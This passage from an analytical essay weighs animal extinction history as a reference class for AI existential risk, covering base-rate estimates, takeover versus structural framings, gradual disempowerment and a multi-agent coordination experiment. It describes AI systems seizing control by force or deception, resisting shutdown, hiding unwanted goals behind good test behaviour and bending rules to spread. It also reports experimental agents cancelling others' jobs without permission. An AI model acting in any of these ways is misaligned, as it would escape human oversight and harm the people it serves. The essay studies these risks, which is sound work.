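The whales' most important advantage over the vaquita was probably that their killers were few and easy to identify. A few dozen factory ships did most of the killing in the Antarctic, and a single foreign observer could monitor each ship. Policing hundreds of small boats is much harder. Hunters also kill whales on purpose, so a hunting ban stops the deaths directly, while saving the vaquita means changing how people catch shrimp. Humpbacks also had many separate populations across several oceans, while the vaquita had one. These cases are too few and too different to establish how much each factor contributed.

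### What a little concern can achieve

These cases bear on what would happen to people if a much more powerful agent cared about them slightly. Such an agent would presumably spare them if it had to give up little enough to do so. Saving whales and wolves came to require little sacrifice from most voters, and both survived. Mountain gorillas survive because people pay for guards and vets.

The vaquita shows that a low price may not be enough to save a species. Mexico paid the $74 million, which was less than a hundredth of one percent of its annual economic output. Its government cared enough to pass a ban, but not enough to check whether the ban was working or to confront the fishers who broke it. Weak concern for a species also has to compete with other weak concerns, and Sheinbaum weighed the vaquita against the incomes of poor fishing towns.

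A more capable agent might avoid some of these failures. Mexico failed partly because it could not control its own fishers, a problem that a single AI system in control of its own actions would not have. Such a system would also notice a decline sooner than Tasmania's parliament did. But if many AI systems competed, those that cared about people would have to restrain those that did not, which would put them in a position closer to Mexico's.

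A stronger party that cares only slightly about a species also tends to set the terms on which that species survives. People decide where European bison may live and how many wolves to allow. In 1909, all of the surviving thylacines would have fitted easily into one national park. If Tasmania had protected them there, the species would have survived and farmers could have kept nearly all of their land, but thylacines would have lost most of the island.

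## From the extinction record to a probability for AI

The history of extinct species shows that a stronger party can destroy a weaker one without meaning to. It is harder to say how likely AI is to do the same to people. Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023), the published version of his draft on base rates, uses extinctions mainly to learn what kinds of things wipe out a species. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, goes further and treats the share of species lost as a starting probability for human extinction. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.)

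### Steinhardt's drivers of extinction

Steinhardt's best-known number, a 5 percent chance over 25 years of a disaster that kills 10 percent of humanity, comes from the history of wars, famines, epidemics and other human disasters. He collected these from Wikipedia and divided each death toll by the world population at the time. Since 1500, 11 of them have killed at least 1 percent of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 0.02 a year. Larger disasters were rarer, roughly in inverse proportion to their size, so he put the rate for events that kill 10 percent at 0.002 a year. Multiplying that by 25 years gives 5 percent.

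This figure extrapolates from smaller disasters. The list in Steinhardt's draft has only two events that killed at least 10 percent of humanity, the Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian, and both happened before 1500. Two events in 2,000 years would give 2.5 percent for a 25-year period, although older records are less complete. The rule also cannot hold for the largest disasters, because it implies that an event killing everyone should occur about once every 5,000 years, and humans have survived for at least 200,000.

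Steinhardt expects AI to add another 10 percentage points to the 5 percent. This is his personal judgement of the chance that a tenth of humanity dies, not that humanity goes extinct. He cites extinct species to explain why AI worries him more than most technologies do.

Steinhardt argues that a predator usually causes an extinction only if its prey has had no time to evolve defences and the predator can live on other food, as Surovell's simulated hunters could. More generally, he concludes that most extinctions come from natural disasters or from another species that the victim has not adapted to and that can survive without the victim.

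AI has some of the same properties. It can copy itself, it adapts quickly, and people did not evolve alongside it. Steinhardt also thinks developers could train AI systems to coordinate in groups of any size, whereas evolution prepared people for groups of about 150. Against this, no earlier technology has caused a catastrophe on this scale, and AI could help prevent famines. He leaves open whether more intelligent species often drive less intelligent ones extinct. In the closest study he found, Dembitzer and colleagues reported that more intelligent mammals were less likely to die out in the late Quaternary. That finding concerns the victims' intelligence, so it provides little evidence about whether intelligence makes a species dangerous.

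### Freitas-Groff's estimates

Freitas-Groff collects several reference classes, including asteroids and other known threats, earlier inventions, and defective products. He gives the most weight to the arrival of a much more intelligent species, and asks what share of existing species died out because of it. His estimates for a fifty-year period range from 0 to 67 percent, with an arithmetic mean of 6.69 percent and a geometric mean of 0.524 percent. Elsewhere in the document he gives these means as 8.24 and 0.907 percent, so the decimal places are not meaningful.

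Seventeen figures lie behind these averages. Four describe the human record directly:

- 67 percent of megafauna genera died out after people arrived.
- 50 percent of megafauna species did so.
- 34 percent of large and medium-sized mammal species did so.
- 16 percent of all mammal species could disappear within a century, judging by their current status.

Ten more figures come from dividing the same four by the number of living great ape or primate species. Freitas-Groff reasons that other apes and monkeys are intelligent too, but as far as he knows they have caused no extinctions. If humans eliminated half the megafauna and the other seven great ape species eliminated none, the average for a great ape species is 50/8, or 6.25 percent. Averaged over about 450 primate species, it is 0.11 percent. The last three figures concern introduced mammals. For instance, each additional mammal predator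 on an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points.

The divided figures largely explain why the two means are so far apart. An arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest numbers, while a few tiny numbers can pull a geometric mean down a long way. Freitas-Groff calculates the geometric mean from odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. His three figures for megafauna species show the effect:

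- **Arithmetic mean:** (50 + 6.25 + 0.11) / 3 = 18.8 percent.
- **Geometric mean:** the odds are 1, 0.067 and 0.0011. The cube root of their product is 0.042, which corresponds to a probability of 4.0 percent.

Without the figure for primates, the arithmetic mean would be 28 percent and the geometric mean 21 percent. Including it lowers the arithmetic mean by about a third and the geometric mean by four-fifths.

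The arithmetic mean is easier to defend here. Forecasters often use a geometric mean of odds to combine several people's opinions about one event, but each of Freitas-Groff's figures is based on a different view of what AI resembles. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will resemble the arrival of humans, which eliminated half the megafauna, and a 90 percent chance that it will resemble the arrival of a harmless monkey. The overall probability is 0.1 × 50 percent, or 5 percent, which is a weighted arithmetic mean.

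Dividing by 450 is harder to justify because it treats AI as an average primate, whereas the second-species argument concerns AI that surpasses people at the tasks they use to control the world. Dividing by eight is more reasonable as a way to express doubt that intelligence leads to extinctions at all. With no division, the four human figures average 42 percent.

Freitas-Groff must also make an assumption about speed, because people took thousands of years to eliminate the megafauna. He gives half the weight to AI that moves at the pace of a biological species and would cause almost no extinctions in fifty years. The other half goes to AI that performs as much computation in those fifty years as all human brains had performed by the time of the extinctions, in which case the full share applies. Halving 42 percent gives 21 percent, about three times his published mean. The estimated risk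 therefore depends heavily on whether the calculation includes other primates.

Freitas-Groff combines all his reference classes to estimate a probability of human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with means from about 0.03 to 4 percent. His estimates of how much of humanity's resources AI would control are much higher, from 5 to 60 percent, with means of about 16 to 26 percent. People already use about half of the world's land, and the wildlife populations that researchers track have declined by an average of 69 percent since 1970, although most of those species still exist. This pattern supports the usual form of the second-species argument, which predicts a loss of control more confidently than extinction. But AI could manage a large share of resources on people's instructions, so his resource estimates do not directly measure loss of control.

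### Choosing the reference class

The choice of comparison matters more than the choice of average. The table uses the extinction counts given earlier for all mammals and the figures in Steinhardt's draft for large ones:

| Humanity compared with | Share that died out |
|---|---|
| A typical species over 50 years, at the natural rate | 0.005% |
| All mammal species since 1500 | 1.4% |
| All mammal species over the past 126,000 years | about 6% |
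| Mammals of at least 10 kg, late Quaternary | 34% |
| Mammals of 50 to 150 kg, late Quaternary | 36% |
| Mammals of at least 1,000 kg, late Quaternary | 79% |

Steinhardt's post describes the 34 percent as a share of all mammals, but the table in his draft covers only mammals of 10 kg or more, and 168 of those 493 species died out. Most mammal species are smaller, and very few of these smaller species died out. Applying the 34 percent to mammals in general would overstate the losses several times over.

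The range is even wider for close competitors such as the Neanderthals. *Homo sapiens* could have eliminated anywhere from about one in 18 human species to all those still alive in the last ice age.

Humanity fits none of these groups well. An adult human belongs in the 50 to 150 kg class and breeds slowly, which was a serious weakness in animals that people hunted. But humans live on every continent, and they eat almost anything, as do the coyotes that survived a century of poison and traps. Passenger pigeons went extinct even though there were once billions of them, so large numbers offer less protection than they seem to.

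Each percentage also counts extinct species, while the forecast is about a single event. The extinction of 168 large mammal species is closer to one test than to 168 independent tests of what happens when a more capable species arrives, because humans were the newcomer on every continent. Turning the share into a probability requires treating humanity as a random draw from the affected species, an assumption nobody can check.

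An alternative is to treat AI as one more invention. Freitas-Groff counted past inventions that an observer might have feared would end humanity, none of which did. He used a standard formula for events that have never happened, 1/(2 + 2*n*), where *n* is the number of trials. Nine broad categories of invention give 1/20, or 5 percent. Counting roughly 80 inventions individually gives 0.6 percent. Laplace's rule, which starts from a different assumption about unknown probabilities, would give 1/11, or 9 percent, for the nine categories. All three calculations use the same evidence, so the estimates differ only because of how the forecaster sets up the problem.

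Critics call this kind of dispute "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep offering a comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on. That is a fair defence of a rough range. The figure for all mammals since 1500 is probably too low a starting point, because it includes thousands of bat and rodent species that people had little reason to disturb, while advanced AI would use the same land and power grids as people. The figure for the largest mammals is probably too high, because hunters sought them out for meat. Before adjusting for the differences between AI and people, a starting point between about 5 and 40 percent is easier to defend than either figure.

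### Whether intelligence decides extinctions

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, deny that superior intelligence decides such cases. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. Scientists believe this contributed to a mass extinction that eliminated three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants.

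The example shows that a species can destroy others without intelligence. This is consistent with the second-species argument, which needs only the claim that a large enough advantage in intelligence is one way to gain power. If anything, the plants are a reason to worry more about side effects, since an AI system could make the planet less habitable without outwitting anyone.

The objection does weaken the numerical estimates. Rats and snails also wiped out island species, large mammals survived alongside people in Africa, and relative brain size did not predict which birds died out. Some of the losses in Freitas-Groff's human figures may therefore have happened more because humans were unfamiliar to the native species than because they were clever. AI would be unfamiliar too, so the figures could still apply to it, though not for the reason the second-species argument gives.

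Richards and colleagues list three ways one species eliminates another: competing for resources, hunting or overconsuming it, and altering its climate or habitat. They say none applies to current AI. Competition and habitat change could apply to later systems, for example if a machine economy covered farmland with solar panels, as in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario.

### Culture and cooperation

Carlsmith raises a related doubt. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. In many environments, a single human without education or help would probably do worse than a chimpanzee. People's power seems to depend heavily on technology and knowledge inherited from earlier generations, and on their ability to work in large groups. The bison hunters, for example, relied on tanners and factories thousands of miles away.

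If culture matters this much, a machine that is cleverer than any individual is not automatically more powerful than humanity. Governments and companies may be a better comparison, because they combine the abilities of many people. Freitas-Groff includes them as a separate reference class, and his estimates of the share of resources they control average 20 percent. They have not replaced people, but they are made up of people, and Carlsmith notes that human abilities and values limit them in ways that would not apply to an organisation made up entirely of machines.

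Carlsmith replies that AI systems could also form groups and develop technology. They start with much of human culture because developers train them on human writing. One system can also pass on what it has learned by being copied, whereas a human child needs many years to learn what adults already know. A lack of such culture may explain why chimpanzees, though much more intelligent than mice, gained no control over them, but that gives little assurance about AI systems that can acquire and share knowledge faster than people.

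Human culture took tens of thousands of years to produce firearms and factories, partly because people had to test ideas in the physical world. AI systems would also have to run experiments and build machines, and the time this takes could give people a chance to notice a problem.

### Dependence on people

Richards and colleagues' other main argument is that AI could not survive without people, who supply its electricity, chips and raw materials. A superintelligent system would presumably recognise that it needs people, as people need the plants that produce their oxygen, and so try to preserve humanity. It would need people until mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data centre construction were all automated. Richards and colleagues predict that this will take a long time because robotics is advancing much more slowly than software.

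Evidence up to December 2026 supports the claim about physical work. AI systems write much of the code at the companies that build them, but people still mine the ore, maintain the power stations and build the data centres, so a system that killed everyone now would soon stop running.

AI's dependence on people makes extinction in the near future less likely, but it offers only limited protection. The settlers of New Zealand depended on moa and still hunted them to extinction. An AI system with better foresight might avoid that mistake, but it would need only enough people to keep the machines running, and only until it could replace them. Dependence also doesn't prevent control, since people control almost everything about the lives of the cattle they depend on.

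How strong the argument is therefore depends on what counts as a catastrophe. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) propose that "existential risk" should mainly mean human extinction, although they acknowledge that philosophers often include permanent collapse or an inescapable dystopia. AI's dependence on people is a good reason to doubt that it would exterminate them soon, but it gives little reason to expect that people would stay in charge.

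Richards and colleagues add that each major step towards a fully automated economy would be a checkpoint at which people could intervene. Swoboda and colleagues list this among the three arguments against AI existential risk that they consider most popular. The vaquita's history gives some reason for caution, because its population kept declining after surveys in 1997 and 2015 gave Mexico clear warnings. But Mexicans were deciding about a porpoise, while people deciding about AI would have their own survival at stake. They would also have more to lose by stopping, since every step in automation would bring profits or military advantages to whoever took it. The checkpoints are real opportunities, but their value depends on whether people agree in advance on what to do at each one.

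### Useful species

People have spared some species they could have wiped out. They keep honeybees, for example, to make honey and pollinate crops. The forum post *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, which mostly uses the fossil record as a warning, mentions dogs as a hopeful exception because both species benefit from the partnership. AI might keep people for similar reasons, such as their labour, knowledge or ability to judge what other people want.

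Benefits of this kind last only as long as the stronger party has no cheaper substitute. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s, but about 3 million by 1960, after farmers and hauliers bought tractors and lorries. Horses did not go extinct, partly because people enjoyed riding them. If AI systems could eventually do everything that people do at a lower cost, human survival would depend on some comparable attachment to people.

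A useful species may also survive only in a form that suits its keeper. There are more than a billion cattle, but their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in Poland in 1627 after centuries of hunting and habitat loss. So mutual benefit is much better evidence against extinction than against loss of control.

The same forum post cites Africa as a reason for hope. Large mammals there evolved alongside humans and mostly survived, and people might likewise adjust to AI as it improves. But the African animals had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt, while new AI models appear every few months. Laws and customs can change faster than genes, so adaptation is possible, but the extinction record has no precedent for adaptation that fast.

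### Foresight and bargaining

Unlike mammoths facing hunters or orangutans facing a palm-oil company, people can study AI before it becomes dangerous, pass laws about it and perhaps make agreements with it. An AI system seeking resources might do better by trading with people than by fighting them, because even a weak opponent can do a lot of damage. Greater capability would make both cooperation and violence easier, so it does not by itself make violence the better choice.

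Humans can bargain, which is an important difference from every animal case. But bargaining requires something to offer and some way to make the other side keep its word. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux, and in 1877, after prospectors had found gold there, it took the land back. The Sioux understood the danger, negotiated and fought, but they could not enforce the treaty. They did survive as a people, whereas the bison had no assurance of surviving the hunters.

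Trade also does nothing to prevent side effects that the stronger party does not notice or care about. Most companies that cleared orangutan forest wanted the land and were not choosing between fighting orangutans and bargaining with them. People would be better able than orangutans to object, if they acted while AI systems still needed their cooperation.

### Design by the weaker party

Carlsmith doubts the analogy mainly because people can shape the AI they build. Developers choose a system's training, test its behaviour and decide whether to release it. No extinct animal had such control over the species that replaced it. The closest parallel in the record is domestication, in which the stronger party shaped the weaker one.

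The reply is that influence may fall short of control. Evolution selected humans for having surviving children, yet many people use contraception. Training might similarly produce an AI system that behaves well in tests but has goals its developers did not want. Carlsmith finds the comparison with evolution "somewhat sobering" for this reason. His overall risk estimate still implies that people will probably avoid a catastrophe, but he based it on his judgements about each step of the argument, not on the frequency of extinctions.

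If design is the decisive difference, manufactured products may be a better reference class than species. Freitas-Groff found that 58 percent of car models had a recall within fifty years of production, and 8 percent had one involving a risk of death. Regulators or manufacturers withdrew 1.35 percent of new drugs for safety reasons. He considers these comparisons among his least informative, because a defect that kills a driver is much less serious than one that could kill everyone. The comparisons do show that careful design and testing leave some dangerous faults undetected. A capable AI system could be harder to recall than a car, because it might resist being switched off.

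Freitas-Groff recommends starting from a base rate and adjusting its odds for considerations like this one. Suppose people's ability to design and test AI divides the odds of extinction by ten. A starting probability of 34 percent has odds of 0.52, which would fall to 0.052, or a probability of 4.9 percent. The same adjustment would reduce a starting probability of 1.4 percent to 0.14 percent.

The factor of ten is only an illustration. It could be much larger if developers learn to check a system's goals reliably, or close to one if dangerous systems can pass every test. Extinct species provide no evidence about its size, because none of them designed the animal that replaced it. Experiments on how well developers can control the AI systems they train are a better guide.

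## Whether the record fits the structural or the takeover framing

People were the stronger party in every extinction or near-extinction covered so far, but the cases have little else in common. This table compares the main ones.

| Species | What killed them | What people wanted | What people knew | Who took part, and whether one decision-maker would have stopped | What gave people the advantage |
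|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice Age large mammals | Mostly hunting, with climate a factor in some regions | Meat | Local scarcity at most | Many separate bands; only a ruler with far better information | Weapons, shared knowledge and other food to fall back on |
| Moa | Hunting and egg-taking, helped by fire | Meat and eggs | That the birds nearby were vanishing | At most 2,000 people in family groups; probably not | Inherited skills, and prey that bred very slowly |
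| Neanderthals | Probably competition for food and territory | Food and places to live | Very little | Many small groups; probably not | Unknown, perhaps a larger population elsewhere |
| Plains bison (survived) | Hunting | Hides to sell | Newspapers gave warnings from 1872 | Many rival crews; yes, to keep up the supply of hides | Guns, railways, tanning and trade |
| Antarctic blue whales (survived) | Hunting | Oil | That whales were scarce, by the 1960s | A few dozen factory ships; probably, to keep up the supply of oil | Fast ships and industrial chemistry |
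| Bornean orangutans (declining) | Killing and forest clearing | Land, timber and sometimes meat | A great deal | Many companies, farmers and villagers; only a ruler who valued the apes | Machines, finance and legal control of land |
| Thylacine | Bounty hunting, probably with loss of prey | Safety for sheep | That it was becoming scarce | Farmers, hunters and a government; parliament could have ended its own bounty | Guns, snares and imported sheep |
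| Vaquita (about ten left) | Drowning in nets | Shrimp and totoaba | The cause, for decades | Hundreds of fishers; yes, if Mexico had enforced its ban | Nylon nets, motorboats and an overseas market |

Only the campaign against the thylacine came close to an intent to exterminate. In every case many people acted separately, and usually none of them could have saved the species by holding back. That is Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk, so the record seems to fit the structural framing in most cases. However, competition can't explain several of the extinctions, because a single ruler would have made the same choice.

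### The structural reading

The structural framing fits best when the harm comes from a system that nobody runs. The hide hunters, the English tanners and the factory owners who bought leather belts each played a small part in emptying the Plains of bison. If any one of them had quit, someone else would have replaced them.

Critch and Tsimerman describe how a machine economy could harm people in a similar way. In their story, robots become common assistants in the late 2020s, and several countries grant them legal rights. From 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon become the main producers and consumers of goods. Farming then earns less than covering the same land with solar panels, so food runs short. Pollution that is harmless to machines also rises in some regions. People protest, but they have become a small minority of voters and customers. Most people starve within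 a few years of the world giving up agriculture.

The closest parallel is the orangutan, which has lost habitat to oil palm plantations much as humans might lose land to solar panels that power AI. The main difference is that humans could also lose votes and wages, which orangutans never had.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose their influence over economies and governments. Both serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can run without human work. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy, and most of them can spend because they earn wages. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate.

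AI could weaken this dependence in several steps. Firms that replace workers with cheaper AI systems win business from firms that don't. Wages shrink, and so does the share of production that goes to human customers. Governments then collect most of their taxes from AI profits and have less reason to keep citizens healthy, educated or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare these governments to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their people. Eventually AI systems may outbid people for land and energy, so that people can't afford even necessities although the economy is very rich.

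Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would move the danger from the economy to politics, because people would then rely on a state that no longer needed them. They also argue that all this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

The third version of the structural reading is based on evolution. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI development already meets the three conditions for natural selection. Companies build varied systems, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever sells, so systems differ from one another, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects competition to favour systems that are hard to switch off or that gain influence at people's expense, even if nobody designs them that way and they have no conscious wish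 to harm anyone.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on that paper, concludes that AI could become "like an invasive species". It describes a hypothetical new kind of human that never dies of old age, thinks and acts 30 percent faster each year, and can create an adult child for a few thousand dollars. At that rate, these humans would reach almost 14 times their original speed after ten years (1.3^10) and 190 times after twenty.

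The rats that Polynesian settlers carried to New Zealand are a vivid comparison for AI because nobody could remove them once they had spread. But the rats spread because they found food, while AI systems have so far spread because people chose to buy and run them. People therefore have a chance to refuse AI systems, as long as they still make the purchases.

### The takeover reading

The takeover framing starts from the animals' point of view. Competition among the hunters made no difference to the bison. Animals faced a stronger party with other goals, and they took no part in the markets and parliaments that decided their fate.

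The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that humanity's fate could come to depend on a superintelligent machine, as the fate of gorillas now depends on people. A central idea in the book is a "decisive strategic advantage", which Bostrom defines as a lead in technology and other respects large enough to dominate the world completely (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). *Homo sapiens* as a whole has had that kind of lead over other large animals for thousands of years.

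The physicist Max Tegmark has often used the western black rhinoceros as an example. He argues that people wiped it out because they were smarter than the rhinoceros and had different goals, not because they hated it. He makes the same point in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, using the example of an engineer who has no grudge against ants but is about to flood a valley with an anthill in it for a hydroelectric dam.

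The rhinoceros is a weaker example than the anthill. Poachers shot it for its horn, so its death was not a side effect. There were many poachers, they were breaking the law, and governments failed to stop them, much as Mexico failed to stop the fishers who drown vaquitas. The rhinoceros was meant to illustrate a stronger party with other goals, but it is also a good example of weak coordination. In addition, the western black rhinoceros was a subspecies, and other black rhinoceroses survive in guarded reserves.

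Tegmark has overstated the record too. The Jamaica Gleaner (2023) quotes him telling Swedish television that people have already exterminated about half of all other species. The highest estimate discussed earlier, from Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine, is 13 percent of known species since 1500. A figure of one half is roughly right only for the large mammals of the Ice Age.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies three explicit premises in the book: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side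 effect, and every existing plan for preventing this is doomed. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about people and put the world's resources to their own use, "we tend to die as a side effect".

Both framings predict deaths as a side effect. The drowning of vaquitas in shrimp nets fits Soares's argument as well as it fits Kulveit and colleagues', so telling the framings apart requires evidence about what would have prevented the harm.

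The moa and the Neanderthals are the strongest evidence for the takeover reading. Even a single ruler who cared only about feeding people would probably have spared neither, so it would have taken different goals, not just better organisation, to save them.

### Whether coordination would have saved the animals

The structural framing fits the cases of the bison, whales and vaquita well, because the people in charge, or the hunters themselves, had something to gain from keeping the animals alive. Coordination would probably have saved millions of bison, an agreement helped whales to recover, and Mexico could still save the vaquita by enforcing its own law.

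Where the stronger party had no use for the animals, coordination did little to protect them or made things worse. Tasmania's bounty on the thylacine, for example, was a coordinated scheme to kill them. Clark showed that a single owner may also choose to drive a slow-breeding species extinct for profit.

The history therefore suggests that competition adds the most danger when the competitors would rather keep the species. If they are indifferent to its survival, they may destroy it with or without rivals.

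In a race to build AI, people would be both the competitors and the victims, at least at first. A hide hunter who helped destroy the bison herds could find another job, but a company or country that wins a race to build a dangerous AI system could be destroyed along with everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue on similar grounds that racing is in nobody's interest.

They begin with the view they oppose, which treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, a developer's payoff depends on what its rival does:

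| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Developer races | 4 | 2 |

Racing scores higher in both columns, so both developers race and get 2 each, although both would get 3 by holding back. The bison hunters were in much the same situation. Suppose racing also exposes the developer to a disaster that costs it 1.5 points on average. Racing then scores 2.5 if the rival holds back and 0.5 if the rival races, so it is the better choice only if the rival races too.

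In the first game, an agreement needs enforcement because each side gains by cheating. In the second, both sides want to keep the agreement as long as each trusts the other to do so. The size of the penalty here is only illustrative. In practice, developers' choices depend on how large they believe the penalty is, so a developer who thinks the danger is negligible is still playing the first game.

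### Whether the stronger party had to seize power first

People own the hardware that AI systems run on and supply the electricity, so they can cut off both. They can also pass laws restricting AI and organise a defence across a continent. Both the structural and the takeover framings of AI risk therefore need a stage in which power moves from people to machines. The animal extinctions had no such stage, because mammoths and other animals had no comparable power over hunters to lose.

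The nearest thing to a takeover is the US Army's defeat of the Sioux, which opened their country to hide hunters. The army had to conquer the people who lived off the bison, though not the bison themselves. Where the weaker party could fight back, the stronger one had to gain control before it could get the resource.

In the takeover framing, AI systems seize control by force or deception, while in the structural framing, people hand it over piece by piece because each step is convenient. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, robots win votes and legal rights before anyone gives up farming, so they never need to stage a coup. One contributor to *Gradual Disempowerment* writes in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that human extinction could follow quickly from a "rogue AI" or come about more gradually.

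The extinction cases give some idea of how a dominant party treats beings it does not need after a transfer of power. They provide hardly any evidence on how likely people are to lose their dominance, or how that would happen.

### Whom the AI systems serve

The people who hunted mammoths did not work for them, whereas in the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, every AI system may work for a person or a company and follow its instructions faithfully. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise distinguish takeover by misaligned AI from a gradual takeover by aligned AI. They argue that the two risks rest on such different assumptions that rejecting one gives little reason to reject the other.

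The structural framing is weakest as an account of extinct animals because the hunters' goals had nothing to do with the welfare of their prey. In this respect, the hunters resemble the misaligned systems of the takeover framing. People with loyal AI systems would have ways to influence what happens that no animal had. An owner could change the instructions, a customer could buy something else, and a voter could demand a new law.

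Kulveit and colleagues would answer that these levers work only while people have money and political influence. An owner who tells an AI system to put human welfare ahead of profit may lose the business to a rival who doesn't. An AI system's loyalty to its owner also doesn't protect everybody else, just as plantation companies serve their shareholders while the shareholders' neighbours breathe the smoke from burning forests.

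Partway through Critch and Tsimerman's story, the robots no longer have human owners to be loyal to. They become legal persons who own themselves, give their earnings to charity and pay only small dividends to their creators. From then on they have interests of their own, and the story resembles the arrival of settlers more than human owners failing to coordinate.

### How intent changes the classification

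Critch and Tsimerman sort every way that AI could kill almost everyone into five classes. In the first, the killing is unintentional. In the other four, the intent to kill comes from states, other institutions, individuals or AI itself. They put each scenario into the earliest class on the list that fits.

A case counts as intentional even if the intent was to kill only some of the victims, so the Ice Age mammals, the moa, the bison, the blue whale and the thylacine would all be intentional cases. The vaquita would be an unintentional case, and so would the Neanderthals if competition for food eliminated them. The orangutan is hard to place because people deliberately kill some and destroy the homes of others. Only a minority of the main cases would then be precedents for the unintentional class, which contains the farmland story.

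The story is near the boundary because the machines intend some of the deaths. When some people turn to violence to regain control, the machines kill them "off as pests". Critch and Tsimerman can still call the catastrophe unintentional because starvation and other side effects cause most of the deaths, and those would have happened without the killings. Their rule therefore depends on which deaths set the catastrophe in motion, and this is often unclear for animals.

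The comparisons with ants are similarly confused. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* compares an indifferent AI system to someone removing an ant colony from a lawn, while Tegmark describes an engineer who floods an anthill to generate electricity. The gardener wants those particular ants gone, but the engineer would be just as happy if they had lived elsewhere. Moving the ants would satisfy both, but it would not satisfy a hunter who wanted to eat them, and most extinct large animals were hunted for food.

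### Many indifferent agents

In a third framing, many AI systems have goals of their own, as in the takeover framing, but they compete and none controls the outcome, as in the structural framing. Each is indifferent to people. The hunters of moa and bison fit this framing better than either of the other two.

Hendrycks considers a world of many AI agents more likely than one in which a single system suddenly becomes all-powerful. People want different systems for different jobs, and several can work in parallel. He warns that humans in such a world may "eventually be disempowered like animals before us".

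In Hendrycks's illustration of the process, one company tells its AI system never to break the law, and another tells its system not to get caught. The second system has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it. Suppose 1 percent of systems bend the rules at first, and the ratio of these systems to the others grows by 10 percent with each new generation of models. They would make up about half of all systems after 48 generations, or 12 years if companies replaced their models every three months. A slight advantage could have let modern humans replace the Neanderthals in the same way.

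By the same arithmetic, a little enforcement might be enough. If inspectors found and withdrew 10 percent of the rule-benders in every generation, the relative number of rule-benders would change by a factor of 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, so they would slowly decline. Enforcement would have to be much stronger if the rule-benders had a larger advantage or were good at hiding.

The argument depends on whether harming people helps an AI system spread. Customers have good reason to avoid products that cheat them, and selection by customers is more like dog breeding than the spread of rats. Hendrycks grants that useful systems will spread, but points out that those that only appear useful will too. Once AI systems trade mainly with one another, pleasing people may no longer matter. Hendrycks expects them to cooperate with people only while people have something to offer.

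Indifferent agents also might not stay separate. If they could bargain effectively, they might divide the world's resources among themselves and treat people much as a single ruler would, which would amount to a takeover by a coalition. If they could not agree, people might gain some safety by siding with one against another, although rivalry between groups of people did not protect the bison.

### An experiment with one agent and with many

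Researchers have begun to test how AI agents behave when they share a resource. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one agent that served everybody with teams in which each person had their own agent. They used up to five recent models and 77 scenarios in four settings. The agents could message each other in some teams but not in others.

In the setting most like a common pasture, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of computing. One example had enough demand to use up the budget almost three times over, so the agents had to decide which jobs mattered most. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible result:

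| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everybody | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could send messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that could not | 7% | 2% |

The failures were mostly unlike overhunting. In larger teams many agents never acted, including 90 percent of the agents in 16-agent Sonnet teams, and much of the budget went to jobs the teams did not finish. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models were more aggressive, cancelling or shrinking others' jobs without permission about four to seven times per trial. Trials with such interference usually scored higher than trials of the same scenario without it, so taking from others sometimes made the group better off.

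Separate agents did worse on average in the other settings too. When personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip, a single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as a team did. But some changes let teams outperform the single agent. In a simulated clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus team's success from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the single agent's 84.3. In the computing-budget setting, adding a team leader helped, and teams of four and eight beat the single agent when the leader was told to rank jobs by value.

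These results are good evidence that capable agents can struggle to coordinate even when their users' wishes are compatible enough for a compromise. They are much weaker evidence about extinction. Unlike an animal population, a computing budget doesn't depend on breeding, so the agents could not destroy next year's supply by using too much this year. More importantly, Paliskara and colleagues gave the single agent every user's requests and had it work for all of them. A single ruler could have protected the moa only if that ruler cared about them.

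### Whether extinction could happen by accident

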